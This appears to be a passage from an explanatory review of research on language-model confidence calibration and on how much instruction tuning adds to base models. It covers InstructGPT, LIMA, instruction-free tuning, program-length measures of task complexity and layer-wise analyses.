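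The new reward greatly improved calibration and hardly changed accuracy. After training on mathematics instead, the calibration error was 10 points with the new reward and 26 with the ordinary one, at almost the same accuracy. The new method also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward mattered much more than this analysis. Leaving out the analysis raised the error on similar questions only from 3 to 9 points, and adding it to the model with the ordinary reward lowered the error only from 37 to 34.

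The improvement was only partial on unfamiliar kinds of question, where the error was still 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

Other methods repair confidence after training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning that reduced the calibration error of a preference-tuned Llama model from 19.5 points to 2.4. Adjusting only the temperature reduced it to 11.3. Training the model on calibration alone brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a base model to correct a chatbot's confidence without needing the right answers. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the method reduced GPT-4o's error from 21.2 points to 7.0. This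 suggests that a base model can retain useful information about how confident even a much stronger chatbot should be.

### Stated confidence and sampled confidence

Damani and colleagues measured the confidence a model states as a percentage, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured how many of its sampled answers agree. Training can affect these differently because a reward for correct answers directly changes how often the model gives each answer, but doesn't depend on any percentage the model writes. For example, a model could give the same answer every time it is asked a particular question, be right on 60% of questions, and correctly write "60%" beside each answer.

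OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities for answer letters were accurate before post-training, but the Qwen2.5 base model that Damani and colleagues tested stated far too much confidence in its answers. They cite an earlier study which found that, in chatbots trained on human preferences, stated confidence was instead better calibrated than the models' own probabilities.

A probability can also be too high on average and still be useful for comparing answers. In the model trained with the ordinary reward, the average probability of the answer's tokens overstated accuracy by 36 points on similar questions. Yet a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time. On mathematics this figure was only 52%, close to chance. By the time a model writes its final answer, its chain of thought has usually determined that answer, so the answer's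 tokens get a high probability whether it is right or wrong.

Reasoning models' stated confidence can still be far off. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano rated texts and stated their confidence. Their calibration errors were 33 and 27 points for humour, and 62 and 45 points on one scale for emotion. The best correction methods, using 1,000 labelled examples, reduced the humour errors to about 3 points or less. But the Brier scores were still about 0.23, and a model that always stated 50% would score 0.25. The correction had fixed the average level of confidence, but confidence still barely distinguished right judgements from wrong ones. Ratings of humour and emotion are partly subjective, so these results may not apply to factual questions.

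Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning improves calibration. Damani and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply, and other work in which slow reasoning improved their calibration.

In the SimpleQA experiment, comparing just two answers from each model improved all four models' scores, even though the models had been told the penalty and could have declined to answer. Disagreement between a reasoning model's sampled answers can therefore reveal uncertainty that the model doesn't act on.

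### Internal signals for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found one such source of information inside Gemma 2 models. They looked at features, the same kind of component that researchers use to trace circuits. Some features were active for familiar athletes, films, cities and songs, and others for unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened the features for unfamiliar names in the chatbot version, it more often declined to answer. Strengthening those for familiar names led it to make up facts about people who don't exist. They had found the features in the base model, so post-training had probably put an existing signal to a new use.

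In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. The model correctly said that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

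These interventions show that the signal affects whether the model answers, but the model can recognise a name without being able to recall a particular fact about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the features that make the model decline, even though it couldn't recall a correct title.

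Neither study shows that the strength of the signal matches the chance of a correct answer, so the signal can't explain why a model would be 60% confident rather than 90%. A signal for familiar names also can't explain much about confidence in a calculation, where the numbers are familiar and the uncertainty is in the steps.

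## How a thousand examples can teach a model to follow instructions

When the chatbot version of Gemma 2 declined to answer questions about unfamiliar people, it relied partly on features that its base model already had. Instruction following may also depend mostly on the base model, because a small amount of further training is enough to produce it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on good responses to about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts and used it for reinforcement learning on another 31,000. For the largest model, all this took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters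 to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time.

GPT-3's failures make this less surprising, because a small model that attempts the task is more useful than a large one that doesn't. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. When they asked what a list in a program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options.

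InstructGPT could also do tasks that were rare in its tuning data, which is harder to explain. More than 96% of that data was in English, yet the model could follow instructions in other languages. It often replied in English when it did so. It could also answer questions about code. The researchers observed both abilities in individual examples and did not measure how often they occurred.

The number of examples did not explain InstructGPT's success. OpenAI also fine-tuned two other versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. People preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections contained many tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

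### A thousand examples and a hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer examples. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with good responses, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of a base model's pretraining data.

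On 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 did what the prompt asked. For kinds of request with no similar training example, such as writing stand-up comedy, 16 of 20 responses did what the prompt asked.

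In tests with a smaller model, more varied prompts and better responses improved performance, but increasing the number of similar examples up to sixteenfold did not. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. When the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed in only 1 of 46. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model conversation from scratch.

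Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain these results. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training, which they call "alignment", teaches it which of many formats, such as exam questions or helpful replies, to use with people.

Both teams also found that the loss on new examples was a poor guide to the quality of responses. OpenAI's loss began to rise after one pass through the training examples, but people's ratings kept improving with more passes. This could happen if tuning makes one style dominant, because the model then gives a lower probability to good responses in other styles. Training after the loss starts to rise may also contribute to chatbots' overconfidence.

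### How many tokens tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared chatbots with their base models one token at a time. They had a chatbot answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chatbot's next token. At 77.7% of positions, both models had the same first choice. At 92.2%, the chatbot's token was among the base model's top three.

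Where the models differed most, the chatbot often produced a word such as "Thank", "However" or "Remember", or part of a refusal. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the models agreed on the breed's name and most of the facts about its size. The base model could write this answer itself if the text began with "Thank you for asking! The". The models also differed more at the start of an answer than later. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, similarly finds that post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer continuations early in the answer.

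If a few words can produce this change, a prompt should be able to supply them. Lin and colleagues gave base models a general instruction and three fixed examples of answers in a helpful style. With this prompt, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or outperformed their developers' 2023 chatbot versions.

The 77.7% figure makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing text that the chatbot had written. A 200-token answer would contain about 45 tokens that the base model would not have ranked first, and its own answer could have diverged at any of them. Reward training also changed few tokens in Qwen3-4B, but those accounted for most of the gain. A small number of changes may also be hard to find. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that a weak chess program may agree with a strong one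 on 95% of moves, but someone would still have to work out which of the weak program's moves to change, and how.

### Training without instructions, or on a single task

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning needs instructions. They fine-tuned two base models with 7 billion parameters on LIMA's responses after deleting the prompts. In other runs, they trained the models on a single kind of task, such as writing a poem with a given title. A language model then compared each tuned model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning. The scores are corrected for length, and 50% means the two models were equally good.

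| Training | Llama 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone gives a model no information about which response belongs to which instruction, so the model must have learned this in pretraining. To check, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often the following was true:

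p(correct response, given the instruction) > p(response to a different instruction, given the instruction)

The Llama 2 base model could already match responses to instructions. It did so correctly for 80% of pairs, compared with 77% after instruction tuning and 50% for guessing. But the base model rarely wrote those responses because other continuations were more probable.

The single-task results are stranger, since the style these models learned suited most requests badly. Yet when the researchers asked the model trained on poems how US states got their names, it answered in prose. The model trained on math problems also gave ordinary answers, but often ended them with the marker and number that end every solution in its training data. Only the chess training failed, producing models that answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because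 chess games nearly always begin with the same few moves.

Since such different kinds of training worked, the change that they have in common may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tried to write one by hand. They left the Llama 2 base model as it was and multiplied its token probabilities by factors from three rules:

new probability = base model's probability × factor / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule made the end of the answer more likely as the answer got longer. The second changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, making "I" less likely, for instance. The third penalised tokens that had already appeared. If the base model gives 50% to a bracket copied from the prompt's formatting, 30% to "I" and 20% to "Kickball", and the factors are 0.02, 0.1 and 1, the new probabilities are 4%, 13% and 83%.

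None of these rules depends on the content of the instruction, but together they raised the score from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of them lowered it to between 10% and 16%. This shows that suppressing a few bad continuations can bring out responses the base model already favours. But about half of the gap to ordinary instruction tuning remains, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample answers they show really good.

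Some apparent instruction following may just be giving answers in the right form. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) stripped the task descriptions in the tuning data down to information about which outputs were allowed. Models trained on these descriptions did about as well as models trained on the full ones. With little training data, instruction tuning scored 43% on unseen classification tasks, while random guessing scored 42.6%.

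### Skills that improve with more data

A good style can also make wrong answers harder to notice. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's examples, and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task.

| Test | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
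| Grade-school math, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Questions that combine several facts, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Grade-school math, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the math answers of the model that was usually wrong. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Hewitt and colleagues also relied on the preferences of people or language models, so they are better evidence that a model responds suitably than that it responds correctly.

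Raghavendra and colleagues then fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters on different numbers of examples, D. Scores rose roughly as a power law:

score ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 1.6. After 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the required format, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the number of examples grew to several thousand.

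This contradicts the claim that a small number of examples is enough for any task. But the models may have become more reliable at using operations from pretraining rather than learning new ones. The math solutions in the training data also split each problem into smaller questions, so a model that copied this format benefited from writing out steps. Because the format was part of the skill, it is hard to say whether the model had learned a style or an ability.

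### Measuring how much information tuning adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the distinction between style and ability with a quantity. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a language model, the definition becomes:

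C(task at score δ, given the model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ using the model

A program that solves most grade-school math problems without a language model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle ordinary English. With a suitable model, it might need only a few lines of code and a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a base model greatly shortens the programs for many complex tasks.

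Earlier researchers had called tuning superficial because it needed only a few examples, a small adapter or a well-chosen prompt. The new definition makes all three comparable because each can be the main content of a program. One program contains training examples and trains the model on them before answering, another contains an adapter's parameters, and a third contains a prompt. Standard software libraries don't count towards a program's length.

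Examples and prompts take up little space because the program can use the model itself to decompress them. Their size depends on the loss:

size in bits ≈ number of tokens × loss per token / 0.693

In this invented comparison, each example has 150 tokens and the loss is 1 nat per token, or about 1.44 bits:

| Main content of the program | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 3 examples | 450 × 1.44 bits | 81 bytes |
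| 1,000 training examples | 150,000 × 1.44 bits | 27 kilobytes |
| Adapter with a million parameters | 1,000,000 × 16 bits | 2 megabytes |

At the same loss, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take up about 135 kilobytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured real programs for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and for Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. A 545-byte program raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best very short programs were mostly prompts. Training examples worked best at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

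Getting the best scores from a base model sometimes required much longer programs. The instruction-following test is IFEval, which uses requests that code can check, such as a minimum word count.

| Base model and test | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, math | 67.6% | about 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, instructions | 68.5% | about 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3, math | 58.4% | about 6.2 gigabytes |

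The last program is about as large as SmolLM3, so it in effect replaces the whole model. A much shorter program may exist, since the full set of math training examples is only about 4 megabytes. No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so all these lengths are upper limits.

After post-training, lengthening the programs beyond about 1.25 kilobytes improved scores only slightly. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on math and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. However, developers had included training data for both tests in the models' post-training, which may partly explain why such short programs were enough.

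### What a short program does and doesn't show

These results support one part of the hypothesis, that most of the information comes from pretraining. When the researchers started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones, none of their programs got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 above 1.1% on math. The same random model reached 26.6% on the instruction test, probably because nonsense can satisfy some of the requests, such as avoiding commas.

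The results don't show that tuning changes only style, because 151 kilobytes can hold much more than stylistic information. At a loss of 1 nat per token, it can hold more than 800,000 tokens, enough for several textbooks on mathematical methods. It is still tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data.

A short program may also be hard to find. The six-digit code to a safe contains only about 20 bits of information, but someone who doesn't have it may need a million attempts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, but not the data and computation they used to find it. Post-training may therefore need a lot of data and computation even when the change it makes is small.

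Their definition also resolves part of the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues, because it includes the score. A few hundred bytes can be enough to score 72% on a test, while each further point takes far more bytes. The hypothesis is then roughly right for a score of 72% but misleading for the highest scores, which much of the work on reasoning models aims to reach.

### What changes inside the network

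If tuning mostly changed word choice, we would expect the largest changes in the last layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 2. In the largest OLMo 2 model, a measure of similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, until about layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer.

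Yet the last layers were not the best place to train. Zhao and colleagues compared adapters of about the same total size in different parts of the models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an adapter in one block of intermediate layers scored 37.5% on grade-school math, while one spread over all layers scored 28%. In the smallest model, an adapter in only the last fifth of the layers scored 13.5%, against 19% for one covering every layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only Olmo 3's output layer also led to low math scores.

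Zhao and colleagues conclude that new information mainly enters the middle layers, but their most direct test was weak. When they swapped blocks of layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version, the MMLU scores in their example changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. The adapter results are clearer, although they mostly concern math and may not apply to instruction following in general.

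Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, looked for something in base models that tuning might later put to use. Xu chose the habit of explaining things by analogy and studied it in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each model, Xu compared its internal vectors on two kinds of prompt, then added the difference while the model answered a neutral question:

direction = average vector for "explain with an analogy" − average vector for "explain technically"

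changed vector = original vector + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the change. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for the quality of its analogy, its fluency and its relevance to the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 1.36 | 3.90 |
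| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3.05 | 3.14 |

Xu argues that the direction exists in every base model but affects behaviour only to the extent that the model has already seen instructions in training. Gemma 2's developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, while Qwen2.5's included it. The direction was nearly the same in the base and tuned versions of the Qwen models, but quite different in the two versions of the Gemma models.

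The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. It is almost certain that some direction separates the two kinds of prompt, because they contain different words. Gemma's base models also scored only about 1.2 for relevance, since they usually don't answer questions. Even with perfect ratings for analogy and fluency, the overall score could not have been higher than:

3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) = 2.4

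The low scores may therefore show only that these models don't follow instructions, which Xu acknowledges as a problem. The tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters provides better evidence that the direction matters, because adding it raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94, while adding random directions of the same size had no effect.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

The use of instruction data in pretraining makes most of these results harder to interpret. If a base model has already trained on many instructions with good responses, as Olmo 3 did in midtraining, 1,000 more examples may only make an already learned behaviour more common.

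Some researchers chose models that were less likely to have already been trained on instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues used a version of OLMo from February 2024 whose developers had not intentionally included such data. It gave similar results to Llama 2, for which they had no such assurance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took their base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining. But ordinary web pages can also contain conversations with chatbots, so these choices reduce the models' exposure to instruction data without ruling it out.

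InstructGPT is good evidence that developers don't need to add instruction data to pretraining on purpose, because it was built from GPT-3, whose training text dates from before chatbots were common. That text still contained many requests with responses, since forums and how-to pages consist largely of them. LIMA's examples came mostly from such pages. A base model can therefore learn to connect requests with responses from text that nobody wrote to train chatbots.

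None of these studies measures how much question-and-answer text a model needs in pretraining. Researchers could pretrain copies of a model on data with different shares of this text, then tune each copy on the same 1,000 examples. If the copies with the smallest shares needed many more examples to follow instructions as well as the others, that would show how much of LIMA's success came from pretraining on such text.

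### New instructions and combined conditions

There is still no good explanation of why tuning carries over to instructions unlike those in the training data. Examples of poems written on request fit both the rule "always write a poem" and the rule "do what the request asks". The models in Hewitt's experiments mostly learned the second rule, perhaps because it required a smaller change to the base model, which already tended to rank the right response higher.

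That explanation doesn't cover the chess result. The chess prompts contained only two players' ratings, so there was no request to follow. But the models trained on LIMA's responses alone, also without requests, still learned to follow instructions.

Instruction following also carried over unevenly in InstructGPT. It could follow requests in French, but when the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of questioning the premise. They suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't predict which behaviours will carry over and which will need their own examples.

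InstructGPT also did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as listing ten films that were made in the 1930s and set in France. Requests with checkable conditions are still difficult for small models. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, scored at best 70.5% on IFEval, so it failed nearly three requests in ten, even after post-training that included data for this test. Its score is only weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 handle such requests.

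Errors compound over conditions as they do over the steps of a solution, so a model that meets each condition 95% of the time may meet all ten in a request only 60% of the time. Conditions can also interfere with one another. A limit of 50 words makes it harder to include six required facts, and a required last word constrains the whole sentence. In the Skill-Mix experiments, fine-tuning on combinations of two or three skills helped models combine four or five, so training on requests with a few conditions may help models meet more. But those skills were mostly compatible, while the conditions in a request may all have to be met within the same few words.

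Researchers could separate these causes by first testing each condition alone. Suppose a model meets three conditions 95%, 90% and 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it should meet all three together in about 68% of its responses. A much lower figure would mean that the conditions interfere with one another. Running the same test on the model before and after post-training would show whether tuning reduces that interference.
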